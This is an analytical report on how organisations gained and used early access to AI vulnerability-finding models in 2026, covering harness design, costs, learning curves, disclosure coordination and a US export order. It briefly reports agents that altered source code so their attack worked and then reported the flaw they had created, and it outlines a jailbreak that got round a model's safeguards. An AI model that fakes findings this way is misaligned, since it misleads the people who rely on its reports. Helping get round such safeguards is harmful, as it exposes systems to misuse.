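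Other companies can copy this design. Tenable's *30 days with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), published in August, also describes fifty narrow searches running at once. It gives the same reasons for building a harness that Cloudflare gave in June: runs that crash halfway, context windows that fill up, and flaws that can be found only by examining several repositories together. Tenable may have read Cloudflare's posts or reached the same design independently, but either way it took only a couple of months.

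Cisco has published its design as a specification, with eight core roles for agents, about 130 requirements and eleven principles, each drawn from a failure in its own system, but it has not published the code. Cisco says in *An Open Specification for Agentic Security Evaluation* that the code depends on its own issue tracker, private cloud and model gateway, and would not run anywhere else.

Each organisation has to do this connecting work for itself. Mozilla built its harness on its existing system for fuzzing, which means feeding a program malformed input until something breaks. Its engineers first watched the agents work and adjusted their instructions, then spread the job over many machines, and then linked it to Mozilla's process for sorting, assigning and shipping fixes. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that other projects may be able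 to reuse a harness, but that the full pipeline is "inherently project-specific". Mozilla needed many rounds with the engineers who received the bugs to get its pipeline working.

In a more technical example, Microsoft's harness often flagged possible flaws in a Windows component that handles log files, but could not confirm them without a log file built to trigger the flaw. Microsoft's engineers wrote a plug-in that encodes how the component lays out and checks its files, so it can build such a file. A newcomer could learn from Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) that such plug-ins are useful, but would still have to write its own.

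Later users may not need long to catch up on scanning itself. Cloudflare took about six weeks to get from a 450-line set of instructions to a system covering 128 repositories. *Security scanning at Foundation scale* reports that in August the Apache Software Foundation, which looks after hundreds of open-source projects, scanned 230 repositories in three days with Mythos 5. The comparison favours Apache, because its three days exclude preparation and repositories vary enormously in size. Still, it suggests that a late start on scanning sets a well-prepared organisation back by weeks rather than years.

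### Checking and ranking the results

A model that looks for flaws will report some that don't exist. Cloudflare found agents editing a program's source code so that their attack would work, then reporting the flaw they had just created. Cloudflare now requires each agent to state who the attacker is and what boundary the attack crosses before it can file a finding, and to supply a test that runs on the untouched code. A separate agent, which cannot file findings, then tries to prove the first one wrong. These rules are short, and anyone can adopt them.

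Ranking real flaws by importance takes more knowledge. Anthropic and six outside security firms checked 1,752 suspected flaws in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% deserved the rating, Anthropic reported in May. An organisation can pay an outside firm for this kind of checking, but the firm will find it harder to judge how much a flaw matters to a particular company, because that depends on where the code runs and who can reach it. Cloudflare's ranking agent searches the company's internal wiki, tickets and configuration files for this information.

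Tenable found that good results depended on the threat model, a description of who might attack a system and how. When its staff left that blank, Mythos Preview produced confident but wrong answers. Tenable wants its most senior expert to write the threat model, "not the most available one". Lee (2026), of the security training organisation SANS Institute, thinks the skill that carries over between tools is judging when to trust a tool and when to overrule it. People learn this mostly by using the tool on a system they know well and seeing where it goes wrong.

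Cloudflare has published the closest thing to a measurement of learning. The share of findings its checking stage rejected fell from 40% to 11%, which Cloudflare credits to giving the agents better information about each system before they start. But Cloudflare also changes models when better ones appear, which may explain some of the drop. More lenient checking would also lower the rate.

### Reorganising staff and repairs

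Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month throughout 2025. More than 100 people contributed code, and others sorted the reports, tested the fixes and managed the releases. Mozilla says the work involved a lot of long days.

Models can also write repairs, with mixed results. Cloudflare let Mythos Preview write its own patches, and a few that went out fixed the original flaw but broke something else. Cloudflare's harness now runs a test before and after each change, and a person has to approve the result. The company puts fixes for the most serious flaws into production within about five days and spreads the rest over 15 to 20 days to avoid changing everything at once. Another company could copy that timetable quickly, but it would take much longer to train reviewers who know which parts of the code are likely to break.

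Without enough reviewers, some open-source projects could not keep up with the flaws Anthropic reported, and by May some maintainers had asked it to report them more slowly. In November, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cited a researcher's count of only 217 fixes against thousands of reports.

Companies can also hire people who already have the practice. Kim came to Microsoft with several other members of Team Atlanta, which had won a two-year US government competition to build AI systems that find and repair flaws. The team had used more than 100 billion tokens on one OpenAI model alone. Kim says the experience influenced everything the group has done at Microsoft, where it had a working product in about six months. The team gained this experience before Mythos Preview existed, so it didn't depend on selective release.

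### What it costs

Tenable published one engineer's bill for June, which covered 71 runs across 37 repositories and came to about $41,718 at list prices. The median run cost about $47, but the mean was $588 because a few sweeps of large services accounted for most of the total. The most expensive run cost just over $9,000. About 60% of the total went on storing text for the model to reuse later in the same session, a charge that a newcomer could easily overlook on a price list.

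The same model also finds different flaws each time it scans the same code. In Tenable's experience, each pass finds half as many new flaws as the one before. If the first pass finds half of all the flaws, the second brings the total to three-quarters and the third to seven-eighths. Tenable stops after three passes. Cloudflare likewise reports that a single run finds only about half of what several runs would.

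A latecomer that reads these figures can budget for three passes and monitor storage, which might save it a good deal of money. But it won't know which of its own services will cost $9,000 until it scans them. Tenable is less concerned about the money than about senior engineers' time, which is scarcer.

### Learning by doing

Economists have studied this kind of improvement since at least 1936, when the engineer Theodore Wright described how the cost of making aeroplanes fell as factories built more of them. Kenneth Arrow built a theory on such observations in a 1962 paper, *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*. He argued that people learn by trying to solve problems, so production creates knowledge. One of his examples is a Swedish steelworks where output per hour of work rose by about 2% a year for 15 years without significant new investment.

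The usual formula for a learning curve is:

cost of the *n*th unit = cost of the first unit × *n*^(−*b*)

Here *n* counts every unit produced so far, and a larger *b* means faster learning. If costs fall by 20% each time *n* doubles, then 2^(−*b*) = 0.8 and *b* is about 0.32. Arrow cites nearly the same value, one-third, for aircraft frames.

Suppose two firms each handle 1,000 security findings a month, their costs follow this curve, and one firm starts seven months before the other.

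| Months since the later firm started | Early firm's total findings | Later firm's total findings | Early firm's unit cost as a share of the later firm's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 51% |
| 7 | 14,000 | 7,000 | 80% |
| 13 | 20,000 | 13,000 | 87% |
| 25 | 32,000 | 25,000 | 92% |

After the later firm's first month, the early firm has handled eight times as many findings. That is three doublings, each of which cuts the cost per finding by 20%, so the early firm's cost is about 51% of the later firm's. Twelve months later, the early firm is still 7,000 findings ahead, but that lead is a smaller share of its total. If the thousandth finding costs $1,000 to handle, the gap in cost per finding shrinks from $488 to about $57 over those twelve months.

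The 20% figure comes from manufacturing. The early users' accounts don't include costs per finding over time, so the true rate could be quite different. The formula also treats every finding as equally difficult, but a firm that has scanned the same code for a year has probably found the easy flaws already.

### When a lead lasts

In the example, the lead fades because both firms keep doing the same work with the same tool. Arrow observed that repeating one task brings sharply diminishing returns, so he tied learning to the arrival of new machines, which give people new problems to solve. New AI models may have a similar effect. If everyone has to start learning again with each model, and the early firm gets each one seven months before its rival, its unit cost returns to 51% of the rival's each time the rival starts using a new model. With a one-month head start, it would be 80%.

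The launch partners repeatedly got early access, while newer members missed some of the older models. Delinea, an identity-security company, joined in September and began with Mythos 5.1 (Lagonsin, 2026, *Delinea joins Anthropic project to test identity security*). The more of what others had learned from Mythos Preview still applied to Mythos 5.1, the further behind Delinea started.

Private data can preserve a lead even when everyone has the same model. Microsoft tested its harness on old versions of Windows components with five years of confirmed flaws, and the harness rediscovered 96% of the 28 flaws in one component. Its researchers study past flaws and patches to design agents that look for similar flaws. They also gave records of their scans to the team training Microsoft's own security model, so past use of other companies' models helped improve one that Microsoft owns. Cisco built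 years of its security group's research notes, test equipment and prioritization rules into its harness, then scanned 1.8 billion lines of code in eight weeks. Early access gave both companies an early chance to use this material, though most of it did not come from that access.

A lead also lasts longer when experienced staff stay. If engineers change jobs often, their new employers gain much of what they learned without the months of trial and error. Microsoft's recruitment of Team Atlanta shows how quickly that can happen, at least for an employer with Microsoft's money.

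### Do new models make old practice obsolete?

One objection is that practice with a particular model loses its value when a better one arrives. Mozilla had tried using GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to find flaws, but false alarms made the work impractical at scale. Whatever its staff had learned about writing instructions for those models was probably of little use by 2026. Cloudflare's notes on what Mythos Preview refuses to do may become outdated as quickly. A better model can also help a newcomer build the harness. Cloudflare used Mythos Preview to improve its own, and the next company can get more help from a later model.

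Nearly all the early users say that the harness stays useful when the model is replaced. Microsoft writes that "the harness does the work, and the model is one input". It can try a new model in its system by changing one setting, and the plug-ins, checks and descriptions of each project carry over. Cloudflare's current prompts keep much of the detail from its first 450 lines of instructions almost unchanged.

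Microsoft was recruiting customers to test its harness when it wrote this, and Palo Alto Networks sells similar help, so both have a commercial interest in the claim. But Mozilla has no harness to sell and reports much the same thing. Having built its pipeline with Claude Opus 4.6 helped it start quickly when it got Mythos Preview. By March it had fixed 22 security flaws that Anthropic found with Opus 4.6, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Mythos Preview then found 271 of the flaws fixed in a single version of Firefox. Mozilla credits both the better model and its own better methods. Because both changed at about the same time, nobody can say how much each contributed.

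Habits that concern the model go out of date fairly fast, but those that concern an organisation's own code, checks and repairs should last. This helps early users, but early access matters less than it first appears because a company can build most of the lasting habits with models already on sale, as Mozilla did before it had Mythos Preview. Microsoft's harness, using only generally available models, scored 88.45% on CyberGym, a test built from 1,507 real vulnerabilities. That was the highest published score at the time.

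A company left out of Project Glasswing in April could have spent the spring learning to check and repair what a public model found. It would have had less practice with the long attack chains that Mythos Preview was unusually good at building, and with the number of serious findings that followed. Palo Alto Networks' *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* and its May update describe a company with both kinds of experience. By May the company had scanned more than 130 products and begun rescanning them with better background information. It had also compared models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which a company with access to only one of them could not have done, and concluded that it needed several because each finds flaws the others miss.

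### Why access can teach very little

In their 1990 paper *Absorptive Capacity*, the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal asked why some firms gain much more than others from the same outside knowledge. They defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new information, take it in and put it to commercial use, and argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. A firm's own research therefore both produces new ideas and helps its staff understand other people's. Cohen and Levinthal warned that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may later fail to notice what it is missing.

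Palo Alto Networks assigned hundreds of its best security engineers to learn how to use the new models, while a regional hospital may have a handful of people looking after all its computers. As Ee and Kraprayoon point out, hospitals and utilities compete for security staff with banks that pay better, and many still run old systems. They also depend on suppliers to repair much of their software. Banks and utilities can take months to install a critical fix once it exists, according to Techstrong TV's *The Case for Global Open Source Security*.

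Organizations that receive vulnerability reports may not be able to deal with them. NHS England, for example, closed public access to some of its code repositories after receiving reports through Project Glasswing. In May the British government issued guidance against closing code to make up for poor security practice, according to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which campaigned for the same position. Closing a repository doesn't fix the code, and anyone who has already copied it can keep looking for flaws.

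A hospital can buy some of what it lacks. Since August, Palo Alto Networks has offered to analyse clients' weaknesses with Mythos 5, according to its *Unit 42 Defends Organizations Against Next-Gen Frontier AI Risks* (2026). This may well be the best choice for an organisation with little or no security team. But the client gets a list of problems and some help fixing them, while most of the practice goes to the seller, which can use it on the next client.

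A small organisation that already understands software can make up for its size with funding and help from peers elsewhere. The Eclipse Foundation, a nonprofit that oversees open-source projects, had access from the start of Project Glasswing and scanned a large body of code with a small team of experts, according to FS-ISAC's *EWS* (2026). It later won outside funding for two AI security roles. The Eclipse Foundation reports that the people in these roles exchange methods and tools with their counterparts at the Rust and FreeBSD foundations and elsewhere. Few hospitals have a comparable group of peers to exchange methods and tools with.

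Small organisations face a further difficulty because learning depends on how many findings they handle rather than how many months they have access. A hospital that could deal with 50 findings a month would need more than 13 years to reach the 8,000 that the early firm in the example handled in eight months, so giving it access a little sooner would make little difference.

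## How does choosing partners make a developer a coordination centre?

A hospital that handles too few findings to learn much from them can still use what larger organisations have learned, if somebody passes it on. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic was the only party in contact with every member. That let it act as a coordination centre, a party that others plan around because their access, information and timing depend on it.

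A coordination centre can form without anyone appointing it, because organisations save effort by dealing with it. If 200 organisations each wanted to compare findings with all the others, they would need 19,900 separate arrangements (200 × 199 ÷ 2), but only 200 if each dealt only with the centre.

Anthropic became a coordination centre in steps. It admitted the first members and set the terms on which they could use the model. Members then reported their results to Anthropic, and by June it could announce that together they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It also heard about uses that had little to do with scanning code. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer at one partner bank.

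A centre that hears from every member can notice things that no single member can. Suppose a bank and a phone maker find the same flaw in a software library they both use. Each knows only about its own finding, but the centre can tell that both are about to report the flaw to the same volunteer maintainer.

In June Anthropic also began giving tools it had developed for partners to other trusted security teams on request. It consulted existing partners before admitting more that month. This made sense because partners know which suppliers they depend on, though a partner may also compete with an applicant. There is no public evidence that any partner kept a competitor out. But each round of admissions gave Anthropic more knowledge to pass on and outsiders more reason to want to join.

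### Admission, information and timing

A developer that chooses its partners has power over admission, information and timing: it decides who may use a capability, who learns what the users found, and when. It can give up some of this power and keep the rest.

Anthropic's agreements with partners had included confidentiality terms, which a spokesperson said the partners had requested. In May, Anthropic told partners they could generally share findings, best practices, tools and code as they saw fit, according to The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). Those they could share with included other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. After this change, a partner could tell a software company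 outside the programme about a flaw in its product, but that company still couldn't use the model to look for other flaws.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since few companies want customers to know about flaws they haven't fixed. Still, the terms probably slowed the spread of lessons that would have been safe to share. Cloudflare published its first account of working with Mythos Preview at about the time the rule changed.

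Anthropic has the most control over timing when its own staff find a flaw in open-source software. The security firm VulnCheck describes a policy with a 90-day window before publication, a 45-day wait after a patch, 14-day extensions and broader exceptions. When a partner finds a flaw in its own product, the partner decides when to fix it and what to publish. The law sets some limits too. Since 11 September, as The Next Web (2026) noted, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to notify authorities of flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

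### Lobbying for a place

Axios reported in June on the lobbying for access to Mythos models and described AI developers as a new centre of power in cybersecurity. It said a company's advantage in the field, which had long come from talent, data and infrastructure, now also came from access to models.

Within ten days of the April announcement, three Indian payment companies, One97, Razorpay and Pine Labs, were pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos to test their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). Several American banks already had access by then. European and British banks were still waiting, and sources said they might get access within days or weeks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026).

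Governments also had to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that American officials were negotiating for access even though the Pentagon had blacklisted the company in a dispute over military use. The model could help the Energy and Treasury departments find weak points in the electric grid and the financial system, which they are responsible for protecting. In late May, European Commission officials planned a visit to San Francisco to request access for the EU, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Members of the European Parliament were furious about the exclusion. One of them, Sandro Gozi, said in The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that Europe could not depend on private companies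 to understand its own weaknesses.

Some of this lobbying was useful, because a payment company knows better than Anthropic which of its systems matter and needs a way to explain that. But an organisation's ability to arrange a call with a developer in San Francisco has little to do with how much damage an attack on it would do, and a regional water company may not even know whom to contact.

Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, published a paper by four Comcast employees who object to private and opaque decisions about access. They write that excluded organisations have to guess whether a developer overlooked them "due to risk, relevance, or relationships". They want priority for organisations whose disruption would harm the economy or public safety. Their rules would probably favour Comcast, which runs communications networks. Their complaint was fair in the spring, when Anthropic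 had published neither a full list of members nor reasons for refusing anyone. Organisations have had less need to lobby since October, when Anthropic published its criteria and opened applications.

### How older coordinators chose insiders

Security specialists have argued for decades over who should hear about a flaw first. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University dates from 1988, when a self-copying program called the Morris worm disabled a large share of the early internet. CERT/CC takes reports from people who find flaws and passes the reports to the companies that can fix them. The flaw largely determines who hears about it early, because CERT/CC has to tell whoever makes the affected product.

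Critics in the 1990s thought vendors used this privacy to put off repairs, and some researchers published flaws on open mailing lists instead. In 2000 CERT/CC adopted a policy of normally publishing flaws after 45 days, whether or not the vendor had a patch. In 2003 an anonymous poster leaked several warnings that CERT/CC had shared privately. The wider practice gradually became a set of written norms, including ISO/IEC 29147, an international standard for vulnerability disclosure. Aspen Digital credits these norms with speeding up repairs and giving honest researchers some legal protection.

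Microsoft runs a more selective scheme, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). It gives security software makers early details of flaws in Microsoft products so they can update their customers' defences, as Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) explains. Microsoft chooses the members. They sign a non-disclosure agreement and typically get the details two weeks before the monthly release of fixes, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts China's Early Access to Bug Disclosures, PoC Exploit Code*.

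A MAPP member can use the same details to attack. In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese firm, Hangzhou DPTech, for leaking information about a flaw in Windows. In 2025 Microsoft notified members about flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. The first known attacks came on 7 July, according to Red Hot Cyber (2025). Attackers got into dozens of companies and government agencies, according to FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025). Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports from researchers, thought a MAPP member had probably misused the information. The dates fit that explanation but don't prove it, since a researcher had demonstrated the flaws at a hacking contest in May and others may have worked them out.

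Microsoft responded by no longer sending sample attack code to members in countries that require firms to report flaws to the government, including China. These members now get only a written description (Paganini, 2025, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*). They can still prepare some defences, but an attacker who obtains the description has more work to do.

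The Meltdown and Spectre embargo shows that selective disclosure can leave outsiders worse off even when insiders behave well. Both flaws arise from the way a processor works ahead on instructions it may not need. That work leaves traces from which a hostile program can reconstruct data it shouldn't be able to read, including another customer's data on a shared cloud machine. Google researchers told Intel, AMD and Arm about the flaws in June 2017. Google and the chip makers then decided who else should know, and brought in large operating-system makers and the biggest cloud companies, including Amazon and Microsoft. They agreed to publish on 9 January 2018.

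The companies published six days early because Linux developers had to make unusual changes to code that anyone can read, and outsiders guessed the reason. Smaller cloud firms such as DigitalOcean, Linode and Scaleway learned of the flaws with the general public. They had the same vulnerable chips as Amazon but no prepared fixes, and several set up a shared chat channel to work out what to do. Nobody had told CERT/CC either. It first advised the public to replace the processor, but soon recommended installing updates instead.

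The embargo also made insiders duplicate work. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, complained that Intel had kept Linux distributors from talking to each other, so they wrote separate fixes for the same problem. In 2019 Linux developers published their own procedure for handling hardware flaws that are still secret. Under it, a small standing team receives each report and can bring in whichever specialists the fix needs, including people from competing companies.

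In all these cases, the coordinator shared details of particular flaws, and an outsider's disadvantage mostly ended once it had the details and a fix. Glasswing partners instead received a tool that could keep producing private findings for months. A firm that Anthropic wrongly left out could therefore miss many warnings, although it could also look for flaws with other models, an option DigitalOcean didn't have in 2017.

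### The public ledger

Central coordination can save maintainers a lot of work. A popular library may receive five differently worded reports of one flaw in a week, which is partly why the Linux Foundation (2026) and several companies launched Akrites, a shared response team, in June. A coordinator can merge the reports, have someone check the result and send maintainers the most serious flaws first.

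Anthropic acts as a coordination centre for flaws its models find in open-source software. The outside security firms it pays to check these findings also write the reports for maintainers. According to Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by 2 November and confirmed 94.2% of them. Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects, but 3,225 of those went to maintainers without the outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for every finding.

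The dashboard includes a ledger with a hash for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short string computed from the full details of the finding. It doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that they haven't changed. This limits Anthropic's power over information a little, because it can't rewrite an old finding unnoticed, though it can still leave a finding out. The ledger had 7,349 entries in November, while Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws.

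| Status in the ledger, 2 November 2026 | Entries |
| --- | --- |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate of another Anthropic finding | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Patrick Garrity compiled these counts in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and called the results a "staggering failure". Anthropic had marked only about 4% of the reported flaws as fixed.

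That figure understates the repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared Garrity's counts with the dashboard and found that maintainers had released fixes for 629 of the reported flaws, about 12%. The 217 are the part of these that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed. Many reports were also new. Anthropic had added 4,613 entries since early September, so maintainers had had less than two months to deal with a large share of them. And the ledger leaves out what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repaired in their own products, which was the main purpose of Project Glasswing. (VulnCheck, as Cornelißen points out, sells vulnerability data and ends its review with an advertisement.)

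Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Garrity also misreads these duplicates as evidence that other people were finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Anthropic had already reported many of the duplicates, so it had been sending maintainers some of the repeated reports that a coordinator is supposed to prevent.

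Even by Anthropic's broader count, though, patches lag well behind reports. The company knew of 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws in May and 629 for 5,087 in November. The share with a known patch rose from 6% to 12%, but the number without one roughly tripled. Recent reports don't account for the whole backlog. About 2,300 entries were still open in early September, and by November the number marked fixed had risen by only 15. Neither count measures how many users have installed the patches or how many of these flaws attackers would have found on their own.

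### Who pays for the coordination

Anthropic found flaws faster than people could check them. It said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. Its new service offers free scans to open-source projects that join and lets maintainers sort the findings themselves.

Some of the bottleneck therefore moves from Anthropic's contractors to volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had made public by early November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine awaited assessment, according to VulnCheck. In October curl began taking reports of low- and medium-severity flaws, which make up most flaws, only in public. It was getting too many of them from all sources, and handling them privately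 took too much time.

If a maintainer needs half a day to check and answer a report, 5,087 reports take more than 2,500 working days, or over ten years of one person's time. The half-day is a guess, and the total doesn't include writing the fixes. Most of the support Anthropic has promised open-source projects is credits for its models. Credits help projects that want an AI model to draft patches, but they don't pay anyone to review the patches.

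Maintainers also worry about losing control. A developer quoted by Yves-Alexis (2026) on a security mailing list complained that the Linux Foundation would copy people's projects and run them through Akrites instead of giving maintainers the money they had lacked for 20 years. Yves-Alexis asked where Akrites had proposed this. The Linux Foundation had said that Akrites would take over only critical packages with no active maintainer. The suspicion is still understandable, because volunteers had little say in how many reports AI companies would send them.

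When many organisations rely on one developer, a failure there affects them all. Fortune (2026) reported that outsiders got into the restricted model through a contractor's systems shortly after the April launch, and that a US government order cut off Anthropic's most powerful models worldwide in June.

Anthropic also has a conflict of interest. It decides who may use Mythos models directly, and since August it has sold scans by Mythos 5 to companies that can't. It is also helping security firms build the model into their own products. An applicant Anthropic refuses may become a paying customer for one of these products. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has refused anyone for this reason, and limiting users to finished results does reduce the risk of misuse. But outsiders can't easily tell whether it made a decision for safety or commercial reasons. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent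 body might eventually be best placed to do this work.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

Coordinated disclosure is designed for flaws that somebody can patch. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had to handle weaknesses that no single company could patch. Researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found them in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The problem is in the mathematics, so everyone who uses the affected methods has to replace them. The replacements use different mathematics and are called post-quantum cryptography because they were designed to withstand quantum computers.

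The two companies told the US government first. In a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. The companies said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public, and they didn't name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. The National Security Agency (NSA) had issued a public warning three days before the statement. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), conflicting warnings that week rattled markets, and the companies and the government coordinated their statements to calm people down.

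The companies had no partner programme for the findings, but they still decided who would learn of them and in what order. Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). It seems reasonable to publish when nobody depends on the broken method and to hold back when many people do. A 90-day disclosure deadline would make little sense for a change that takes large organisations years.

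The developers also acted on the findings. They moved the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems to be finished sooner. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports both this change and their decision to restrict access to the research. Waiting would have been careless, since both companies hold customer data and models that thieves would like to copy. But they could start planning as soon as they found the weaknesses, while a bank without early access could start only after the public warning. Outsiders cannot calculate how long that head start was, because the companies are also withholding the exact dates of discovery.

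Who is told first also matters to foreigners. The NSA both protects American networks and intercepts foreign communications, and it can use knowledge of a weakness for either job. A European bank that relies on the same cryptography had no part in deciding when it would be told. The companies said they had pressed for moving "responsibly and quickly", but they did not say who made the final decision on the date.

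Both developers are now adding safeguards so that their models won't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This should slow criminals who rely on those models, but it may also hinder outside cryptographers who want to check the companies' findings or look for faults in the replacement standards. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. It doesn't mention any access scheme for cryptographers.

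## When does a government decide instead?

Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses but kept control of the findings. In June 2026, the government had gone further and decided, for a few weeks, who could use the two companies' newest models. It began by inviting companies to share models early, then issued an export order to Anthropic and made a request to OpenAI.

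### The invitation

On 2 June, the day Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It concerns "covered frontier models", AI models whose hacking ability exceeds a threshold. Officials set the threshold with a classified benchmark, and the director of the NSA decides which models exceed it.

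Under the order, a developer may ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before any "other trusted partners" get it, and may work with officials to choose those partners. RUSI calls this a "preview before the preview". For example, if a developer wants its launch partners to start on 1 September, the government could have the model from 2 August and help choose the partners.

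All of this is voluntary. Under the order, these provisions can't be read as permission for mandatory licensing. The legal journal Just Security argued that Trump couldn't have created a licensing system through the order anyway, because that requires a new law or an existing statutory power, and the order invokes neither. But other laws already gave the government power over exports.

### The export order

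Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but only Fable 5, the version with strong safeguards, was on general sale. On 12 June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A German engineer in San Francisco was therefore in the same position as one in Berlin. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

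Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later learned more and described it in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The evidence behind the shutdown came from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's launch partners, who had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

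Anthropic considered the order badly out of proportion. When the company repeated the tests, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the exploit demonstration, even its own small Haiku 4.5. If that is right, foreign attackers could get elsewhere anything the order kept from them. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, although it reports that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, also judged the safeguards extraordinarily strong. The jailbreak may not have been the government's only concern. According to an Axios report quoted by 9to5Mac, the administration had already tried and failed to stop Anthropic from releasing the model.

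### Who kept access and who lost it

The directive named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the early partners that still had Mythos Preview, the April model, could keep using it. Cisco and the industrial-security firm Dragos confirmed that they had kept access, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). Whether a partner could keep working that week depended on which version it had, not on how much harm an attack on that partner would do.

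ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was among those without access. The order also affected the American government. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that parts of the NSA, whose director decides which models are covered, had lost access.

On 26 June the government cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Fable 5 remained unavailable (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, but it probably came back first because officials could check a list of a hundred or so institutions, while nobody could check all of Fable 5's users.

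Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government expanded early access to major new models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for officials' own tests. Anthropic was already doing some of this, but 18 days after the directive it had promised much of what the June order had only invited developers to do.

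ENISA waited much longer. *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (AFP, The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the EU had been negotiating for access. The agency's access to Mythos 5 became public on 10 September, three months after selected partners had received the model (Bertuzzi, 2026, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*). The export order accounts for only 18 days of the delay. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the US government on access for international partners, so Anthropic, the US government or the talks with Brussels could have caused the other ten weeks. Anyone could already download the weights of GLM-5.3 by the time ENISA's access became public.

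### OpenAI's limited preview

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of the Mythos 5 clearance, but only for about 20 companies. The company had shown officials the model and its plans, and they had asked it to limit the initial release. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), drawing on The Information, said the request came from two White House offices. Officials reportedly thought a staggered release would let American intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model.

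Accounts differ on who chose the 20 companies. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" their participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them, and TechSpot described case-by-case approval. OpenAI was still doing the choosing if it only had to report the names, but if it needed approval, officials could veto its choices, and their criteria are unclear.

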